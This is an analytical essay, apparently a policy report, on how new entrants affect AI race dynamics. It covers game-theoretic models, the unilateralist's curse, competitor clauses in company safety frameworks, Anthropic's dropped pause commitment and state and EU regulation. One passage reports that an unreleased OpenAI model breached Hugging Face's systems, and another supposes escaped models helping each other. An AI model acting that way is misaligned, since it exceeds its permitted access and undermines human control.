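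The effect of adding competitors also depends on whether each one adds to the total risk, which depends on the kind of disaster expected. If the first transformative AI settles the outcome for everyone, only the winner's precautions matter, as in the Armstrong model. If people could lose control of any sufficiently capable system, each developer adds another chance of catastrophe. With an independent 5% risk for each developer, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14% with three developers and 26% with six. But the risks may well not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and some distil the same models, so they could all have the same hidden flaw. In that case, six developers would be only slightly more dangerous than one.

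A newcomer six months behind the leaders reaches each level of capability after they have had time to study it and perhaps find some defences. If the newcomer uses those defences, it should add less than a full share of the hazard.

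## What one more risk-tolerant developer changes

Most of the race models above assume that developers are equally willing to take risks, so a newcomer affects the race only by adding a competitor. Real developers differ in their risk tolerance, and one that accepts far more danger than the rest might change the race more than several ordinary entrants would. Polborn's 2025 model takes this idea to an extreme: the most risk-tolerant developer determines how much danger everyone faces.

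### Everyone matches the boldest

Each of N developers chooses how much freedom, x, to give its AI, between zero and some maximum. More freedom makes an AI more useful, and so more likely to beat its rivals. But if any AI's freedom reaches an unknown threshold, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x that any developer chooses.

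A catastrophe is worth −1 to every developer, losing the race is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which varies by developer and measures risk tolerance. A developer with a π of 0.1 would accept at most a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning, while one with a π of 3 would accept up to thirty points. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first had a π of zero. Compton's colleagues had suggested that a bomb might set off the ocean or the atmosphere, and he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such risk. He later decided he could accept a chance of up to about three in a million.

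The developers end up at the same x, for the following reasons.

1. If a developer is stricter than its boldest rival, it can loosen its restrictions slightly and become more likely to win. The danger stays the same, because the rival's x is still the highest.
2. It therefore keeps loosening until it has caught up. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one where nobody chooses at random), all developers choose the same x, however much some of them fear a catastrophe.
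3. Once they are level, becoming stricter only makes a developer more likely to lose. The remaining temptation is to loosen further, and it is strongest for the developer with the highest π. If that developer is content to stay, so are all the others.

When a developer's chance of winning is proportional to its x, a shared level can hold only if

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε

where π is the highest in the group. The left side is the pressure to loosen restrictions. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1%. Developers stop, in other words, where the next step is dangerous enough to outweigh the pressure. Polborn also works out a simple case in which the probability of catastrophe rises in a straight line with x. In the safest equilibrium, that probability is the pressure divided by one plus the pressure.

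| Developers | Highest π | Pressure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0.167 | 14% |
| Three | 1 | 0.167 | 14% |
| Four | 1 | 0.150 | 13% |
| Two | 3 | 0.300 | 23% |
| Three | 3 | 0.333 | 25% |
| Four | 3 | 0.321 | 24% |

If two developers have a π of 1, adding a third with the same π changes nothing. Adding a third with a π of 3 doubles the pressure, from 0.167 to 0.333, and raises the probability of catastrophe from 14% to 25%. The first two developers keep their values but now take the same risks as the newcomer.

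Polborn claims that extra competitors reduce recklessness because, with more players, a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. But going from N developers to N + 1 reduces recklessness only if π is below N² − N − 1, which means below 1 for the step from two to three. Polborn considers this a mild condition, since somebody with a π of 1 would be willing to toss a coin between winning the prize and ending the world. It is less mild under his broader reading of "catastrophe", which includes mass unemployment, because a company might well risk that for a dominant position.

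The claim also assumes that the highest π stays fixed, although any newcomer could have a higher π than every existing developer. In the table, changing the highest π has a much larger effect than changing the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, later found that having more developers makes the race more dangerous, so the benefit of extra competitors is doubtful in any case.

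Maximal recklessness is also always an equilibrium, even when every π is tiny. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a careful developer would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn notes that players who choose one after another can avoid this outcome and reach the safest equilibrium. This is mildly encouraging, because AI developers release models in sequence. But if a small advantage almost always decides the race, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium.

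The prediction that every developer matches the boldest one holds only if matching has no downside. If each careless developer adds a separate danger, a careful one that loosens its restrictions raises the total risk, so it has a reason to stay stricter. Polborn also accepts that less eager developers may stay behind if a higher x costs money. A bold newcomer would then lead the others to take more risk, but perhaps not as much as it does.

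### When holding back depends on trust

A developer can benefit from restraint as long as its rivals are restrained too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other will, than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

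In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the home country rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the home country values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5, a shared outcome at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, letting it win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and beating it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the home country should rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the home country should hold back. Two countries with these values could both hold back without a treaty if each expected the other to.

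A newcomer that doesn't believe in the danger would upset this. It expects a certain 1 from rushing and a certain 0.75 from holding back, so it rushes whatever the others do. A very ambitious newcomer would have the same effect even if it accepted Carlsmith's probabilities. If it considers a rival's victory worthless and a shared outcome worth 0.5, rushing is worth 0.5 to it and holding back only 0.45. Either way, the other developers face a rival that is certain to rush, which removes their reason to wait. Carlsmith recognises that an actor who dismisses the risk may race regardless and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

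Suspicion that a rival will never stop can do similar damage. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm is either rational and willing to stop if its rival does, or of a type that never stops. Neither knows which type the other is. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. When trust is intermediate, two rational firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When it is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

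Better information about a rival does not always help in this model. A firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is at an intermediate level, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, though very fast detection restores it.

The model has only two firms, but its logic probably applies to larger groups. A newcomer with no record of keeping safety promises could make established developers less willing to stop, even if it would have been willing to stop with them. Outside inspection would help such a newcomer more than another statement of good intentions.

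### Careful developers can be wrong

A newcomer can also add danger through an honest mistake. Compton's limit of three in a million depended on the physics behind it being correct, and weapon designers of that period did make mistakes in their physics. Polborn mentions a later hydrogen bomb that released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had thought one of its ingredients, lithium-7, was nearly inert.

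Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a harmful step alone. Each person independently estimates whether the step would serve the common good. If each wrongly approves it with probability p, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

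With an error rate of 10%, at least one of three developers proceeds in 27% of cases, and at least one of eight in 57%. This can happen even if no developer is selfish, reckless or biased. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth when more people make one. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most.

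The chance of a harmful step depends on a newcomer's judgement as well as the number of developers. If a fourth developer with the same 10% error rate joins the first three, the chance rises from 27% to 34%. If the fourth developer's error rate is 30%, the chance rises to 49%, slightly more than if three developers with 10% error rates had joined instead.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the step. Releasing open weights is such a step. If seven developers keep their dangerous models private and an eighth publishes the weights of a similarly capable one, anyone can copy it, and the other seven cannot recall it. A developer can at least withdraw a closed model from its own servers.

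### How independent the mistakes are

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. This is doubtful, as it is for hidden flaws in their models, because developers read the same papers and run many of the same tests. Suppose that half of each developer's 10% error rate comes from a mistake they would all make. The chance of a harmful step is then 19% with three developers and 38% with eight. If all their mistakes were shared, it would be 10% regardless of the number of developers.

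However, shared mistakes make it more likely that all three developers approve the harmful step. This would happen in 0.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 5% of cases in the half-shared example, and none of them could then warn the others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that a race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early to gain an advantage, is more likely when their technologies are similar. Similarity between developers therefore weakens the unilateralist's curse but may increase the pressure to hurry.

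There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who judged a project to be a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so those who can act would be unusually optimistic. Many people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build do not start companies to build it, so the average error rate among developers may be higher than among experts in general.

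### Remedies for the curse

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for everyone to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A developer about to release a model could show its test results to its rivals and hear why they had held back. But some evidence is dangerous to share, competitors have commercial reasons for secrecy, and people who have seen the same facts may still disagree.

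A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by asking how good the step would be if everyone else had considered it and said no. In one worked example, the true value of a step and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise stresses that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not those who allow for their fallibility. An overconfident newcomer is the least likely to make this correction.

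Finally, developers can leave the decision to a group, by obeying existing rules or holding a majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. Such a norm works only if everyone capable of acting respects it. The scientist He Jiankui broke one when he created gene-edited babies in 2018. National laws may only move the problem from developers to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

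A serious objection is that this reasoning would have required many people now admired for acting alone to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. A later essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly.

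Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests a better test of when the argument applies, which is whether institutions make individual over-optimism harmless. They often do. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. The curse is dangerous where such protection is missing, which is the case for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thinks future AI fits all three categories.

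He adds that small companies need to worry about it less than large ones, since regulators can more easily restrain them afterwards. This was a reasonable view for most products in 2016, but it does not hold for a small company that publishes a powerful model's weights.

### An experiment with a simple race

The models above assume that developers respond to what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They paired strangers and asked each person to run an imaginary company in a technology race.

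In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

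The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They later added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. They also expected risk preferences to matter, but participants' choices before the race among six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a large but uncertain one, did not predict who would play Unsafe.

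Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the main sample of 338 participants, so these findings are exploratory. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant played Unsafe. After an opponent played Unsafe, the odds that the participant would too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so part of the larger effect may come from lasting differences between pairs.

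The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant only in the analysis that included first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

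Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players with four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. Two copiers who start with Safe stay safe for the whole race, but a copier who starts with Safe against someone who always plays Unsafe switches to Unsafe from the second round onwards. Copying therefore produces much the same result as the matching in Polborn's model, although it doesn't require players to calculate anything.

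The participants risked a few pounds of winnings, whereas AI executives could risk a company or other people's lives. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, while an AI catastrophe would hurt the losers too. Every participant had one rival, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a third competitor enters. It provides modest evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness, but little evidence about how strongly a real developer would respond.

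### Character, position and the chance of winning

A newcomer's position can make it act recklessly even if it is not reckless by character. In Polborn's model, π is what a developer gains by winning instead of losing, divided by what it would lose if a catastrophe happened instead of an ordinary defeat. If a developer values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −10, its π is 10/10, or 1. If losing the race would also bankrupt it, so that losing is worth −5, its π becomes 15/5, or 3. This doubles the pressure it puts on a three-way race, even though its values have not changed. Amazon and Meta have other businesses to fall back on, whereas a start-up that builds only frontier models may not survive if it loses.

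The experiment also suggests that position and a rival's behaviour matter more than a general willingness to gamble. It could not test whether they also matter more than beliefs about the risk, because every participant saw the exact risk on the screen. Real developers have to estimate the danger themselves, and one that thinks it is near zero will race from any position. A newcomer's beliefs about the danger therefore probably matter more than its willingness to gamble, and its position may matter more than either would for a developer far from the frontier.

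A developer's position in the race also determines how long others can slow down to work on safety. Carlsmith discusses "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead slows down for safety work but can do so only until its lead runs out. If the established developers paused together while the best newcomers carried on, the newcomers would catch up in roughly half a year. As Carlsmith points out, a developer that left the race would not remove the danger posed by those that remained, though it could still do safety research for everyone's benefit.

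A less cautious newcomer might also be more likely to take the lead, because it can put more of its resources into capability. Over time, the most powerful systems could end up with the least careful developers, even if nobody copies them. The size of this advantage depends on what share of resources safety takes up. Suppose a leader devotes a quarter of its resources to safety, a newcomer with equal resources devotes none, and progress is proportional to what remains. The newcomer would need 18 months to close a six-month gap. If the leader had a third more resources than the newcomer, the gap would never close.

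Many newcomers have far less computing power than the leaders, and cutting safety work would not make up for that. It would most help a newcomer whose resources already matched the leaders'. Even that newcomer could lose part of what it saved, because an AI that misunderstands instructions or behaves unpredictably is less useful to customers. Careful developers may also find it easier to attract money and skilled staff. Being first is also valuable in pharmaceuticals, but regulation, liability and customers' demands have kept companies from abandoning safety to achieve it.

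Being less careful probably helps a developer more with timing. A developer that tests a finished model for two months releases it two months later, and extra chips may do little to shorten the wait if the testing depends on outside experts. A leader whose nearest rival is six months behind can accept that delay. But a leader with a less careful newcomer only one month behind would lose its place by testing for two months.

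## How established developers respond to new competitors

Several companies say in their safety frameworks how they might respond to a less careful rival. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Some frameworks allow the developer to weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

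The argument for relaxing safeguards in response to competitors depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company may prevent very little by refusing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations they counted with safety frameworks compare their risks with competitors' in this way. Their brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

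### What the clauses allow

The table quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For the other four companies, it uses the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

| Developer | Version | Wording | Conditions and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" | It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
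| Anthropic | July 2026 | It may take into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | It must publish a comparison with competitors, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Covers protection of model weights |
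| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | Defines the threshold itself |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds "over and above currently available tools and information" | The comparison includes open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | May include other models |

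OpenAI and Google DeepMind state openly that they may relax a requirement in response to competitors. Meta's threshold for critical risk takes into account the models that rivals have released. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's next model may not count as critical, so Meta would not have to relax a requirement or announce a change. It is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

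OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause that lets it lower a requirement. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions for lowering a requirement apparently don't apply to this judgement. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may soon change.

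### How one newcomer could affect several companies

Suppose five careful developers each run a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, or about 0.5% combined. A newcomer then releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and a 2% risk, which brings the total to about 2.5%. One of the five responds by dropping its most expensive safeguards, and its own risk rises to 0.5%. That is still a quarter of the newcomer's risk, and it adds only 0.4 percentage points to the total.

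If the other four make the same choice, the total reaches about 4.5%, and the five careful companies together have added as much risk as the newcomer did. Each decision also looks smaller than the one before it. The first company raises the total by 16% and the fifth by only 10%, because the total is already higher by then.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster race to the bottom, in which a single defector leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival only prevents it from falling to the level of the least careful developer. If all five companies in the example raised their risk to 1.9%, each would still be safer than the newcomer, but the total risk would be about 11%. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent this, but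 Williams and colleagues point out that companies do not explain how they would judge this.

The example assumes that each company's risk adds to the others'. For misuse, whether the risks add up depends on what criminals would do. A second lax model adds little danger if criminals already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. Someone who uses a familiar chatbot might also never manage to switch to running a large open-weight model.

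Established developers have a weaker case for relaxing safeguards against accidents. If a popular chatbot starts giving worse health advice, more people come to harm, even if a newcomer's model was already giving its own users bad advice. Loss of control is similar, since each risky model can make it more likely. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might help each other.

A company must also establish that its rival is as capable and less careful. Capability is hard to judge even in a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Outsiders can test how often a rival's model refuses dangerous requests, as Mistral did, but they can't easily see how the rival monitors accounts. A company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards may be too quick to conclude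 that its rival has weaker ones.

### The companies' defence

OpenAI argues that a careless release by a rival limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. As of July 2026, Anthropic considered this situation likely enough to prepare for but wrote that it had not yet arisen.

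This is a better argument against pausing unilaterally than for weakening existing protections. A developer could lose its position during a long pause, but it usually gives up much less by filtering questions about biological weapons. Anthropic seems to accept this difference, since it promises to maintain or improve its current protections against such weapons whatever other companies do. But some safeguards require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

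The law may discourage companies from using the clauses that let them remove safeguards. A company that identified a danger, guarded against it and then removed the protection will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

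### Promises to pause

Anthropic has changed its promises the most. In 2023 it wrote that its safety levels would require it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

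In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act. The May 2025 edition still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

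On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

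Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay development and deployment of "highly capable" models, which could automate the company's research or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
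- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

A single newcomer could stop both of Anthropic's promises to pause from applying. If the newcomer was about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic could not claim to be alone in the lead. If the newcomer also had no convincing safety case, Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors were careful. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it made clear in April 2026, but its promises would not require it to.

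The new policy requires more disclosure in return. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. The insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a firmer promise. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is giving up hard commitments but considers it more honest to do so openly than to break them quietly later.

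OpenAI has kept its threshold for dangerous models and acted on it. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first framework, from December 2023, limited deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability and while it develops one with "Critical" capability.

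In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, looked like it might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

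Competition does not rule out one developer slowing down alone, at least for a few weeks after a frightening incident. In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly when one developer holds back, so a long pause would put that developer at a much greater disadvantage than a short one.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but still argues that some safeguards have limited value to society unless the whole industry uses them.

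In February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without it, so the promise could stop applying if a rival released a model that enabled the same harm, even if Meta's policy stayed the same.

Newcomers have often promised less than the established developers. In December 2025, eight of the twelve companies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. Anthropic, one of the eight, removed its commitment two months later.

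### Did DeepSeek's R1 lower standards?

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason step by step, on January 20, 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The months after its release are a good period for studying whether a newcomer can push established developers into taking more risks.

A week after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, which is some direct evidence of haste. It is less clear which releases were affected. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but it had announced in December that the model was due around the end of January.

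Most of the evidence on safeguards is about timing. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have caused that change. Google DeepMind added its clause on February 4, two weeks after the release, and had probably drafted much of the text earlier. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks the same month. A promise companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish such policies in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, explains that timing better than R1 does.

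OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most plausible example of a response to a new competitor. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". xAI had released Grok 3 in February, but the clause doesn't name a rival, so OpenAI may have been thinking of several competitors or of future ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so that trend may have started long before R1.

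R1 probably sped up at least some of OpenAI's releases, if Altman meant what he wrote, but nothing here shows that it weakened a particular safeguard. Such an effect would be much easier to trace if a company used its adjustment clause, because OpenAI, for one, has promised to announce any adjustment publicly.

### When the newcomer is cautious

Anthropic was itself a newcomer in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. It published the first responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine had defined dangerous capability levels, and eleven had described how they would protect their model weights.

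The order in which companies adopted safety policies is the best evidence that a cautious entrant can raise standards. Anthropic went first, but the others might have acted without it, since METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023 and governments pressed companies to adopt it. Clauses allowing exceptions because of competitors appeared in a similar order, first in Anthropic's policy, then in Google DeepMind's and then in OpenAI's. If this order suggests that other companies copied Anthropic's safeguards, it would also suggest that they copied these exceptions.

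A cautious newcomer could also influence others by making safety cheaper. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost it no more. A small company with a better way to detect misuse could therefore improve safety at a much larger one. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, so this kind of influence works best for safeguards that developers can add quickly.

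The opposing view is that Anthropic mainly added a strong competitor. Its models lead several of the tests described earlier, and METR found that its progress is accelerating. The critic on LessWrong also believed that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities, although many employees disputed this. Anthropic also contributes to the "heightened competition" that it blames for the end of its pause commitment.

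In Gan's scenario, going from two developers to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. By this rough estimate, a cautious third developer would have to reduce the cumulative hazard by nearly half, through its example or its research, just to offset its own entry. The required reduction would be smaller in a less dangerous scenario, or if the entrant's founders would otherwise have sped up an existing developer.

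Anthropic's effect on the AI race is easier to observe than its effect on safety, because benchmarks measure capability and nothing comparable measures the accidents its example may have prevented. The spread of safety frameworks mostly shows that companies have adopted similar documents. A rival delaying a profitable model because Anthropic had delayed one would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence on safety.

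### When competition supports safety

In most industries, competition gives companies some reason to make safer products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, describes the conditions for this. Companies and customers must both know how safe a product is, customers must prefer safer products, and companies that cause harm must face consequences such as lost sales, damaged reputations, lawsuits or regulation.

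AI meets these conditions only in part. A business will soon notice if a programming assistant deletes its files, and may switch to a more reliable one. It is much less likely to notice that the same model could help someone attack a power grid, and most victims of such an attack would not be the developer's customers. Competition is therefore more likely to make AI reliable in everyday use than to prevent catastrophes. Independent comparisons such as the AI Safety Index can inform customers but can't make them pay to protect other people.

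The pressure to skip safety work also depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues stress that later companies often have advantages of their own, because they can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If the best newcomers can stay within about half a year of the leaders, a few months' lead is worth less, and companies have less reason to skip safety work to gain one. This would change if automated research let the leader pull ahead permanently.

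Where markets are not enough, companies have to cooperate, each developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make this more likely. They fit into a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that all of a developer's rivals are careful. Being careful is worth a to the developer if they are and b if they aren't, while being careless is worth c if they are careful and d if they aren't. The developer should be careful when

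pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Developers cooperate more easily when they trust each other (high p), gain a lot from being careful together (high a) and lose little if they are careful but a rival is not (high b). It also helps if a developer gains little from being careless while rivals are careful (low c) and if everyone suffers when all are careless (low d).

Suppose that a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 3. The developer should be careful if p is above 60%. With two rivals, each independently 80% likely to be careful, the chance that both are careful, p, is 64%, so the developer stays careful. If a third, equally reliable rival enters, p falls to 51% and carelessness becomes the better choice, because the developer now has to rely on one more company.

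If the developer came to see a careless race as more dangerous, lowering d from 3 to 1, it would need a p of only 33% and could tolerate the newcomer. It still could not tolerate a newcomer with no track record and an even chance of being careless, because p would fall to 32%. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on shared problems and more outside oversight, either of which could help such a newcomer earn trust.

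## Which rules reach new developers and which miss them

A new developer can earn trust more easily if outsiders can check its work. The law may require it to accept such checks, depending on how much computing power it uses, how much it earns and where it offers its models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other American state laws. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General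 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

| Regime | What triggers it | Main duties | Newcomers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | Efficient developers, and for most duties start-ups with little revenue |
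| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a registration | The same, and probably government bodies |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same as in New York |
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU; for the strictest duties, more than 10²⁵ operations or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers that stay out of the EU market |
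| China's 2023 measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration of algorithms, control of content | Developers with only foreign users or internal uses |
| US pre-release framework | Volunteering | Early access for the government | Any developer that declines |
| United Arab Emirates (as of 2025) | No trigger specific to frontier models | Data-protection law and voluntary AI principles | Almost all |

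The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one and does not depend on revenue. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that California and New York have no explicit power to do this. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company without revenue can still be fined. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that no US state law covers as many models, or as many kinds of risk and harm, as the EU's rules.

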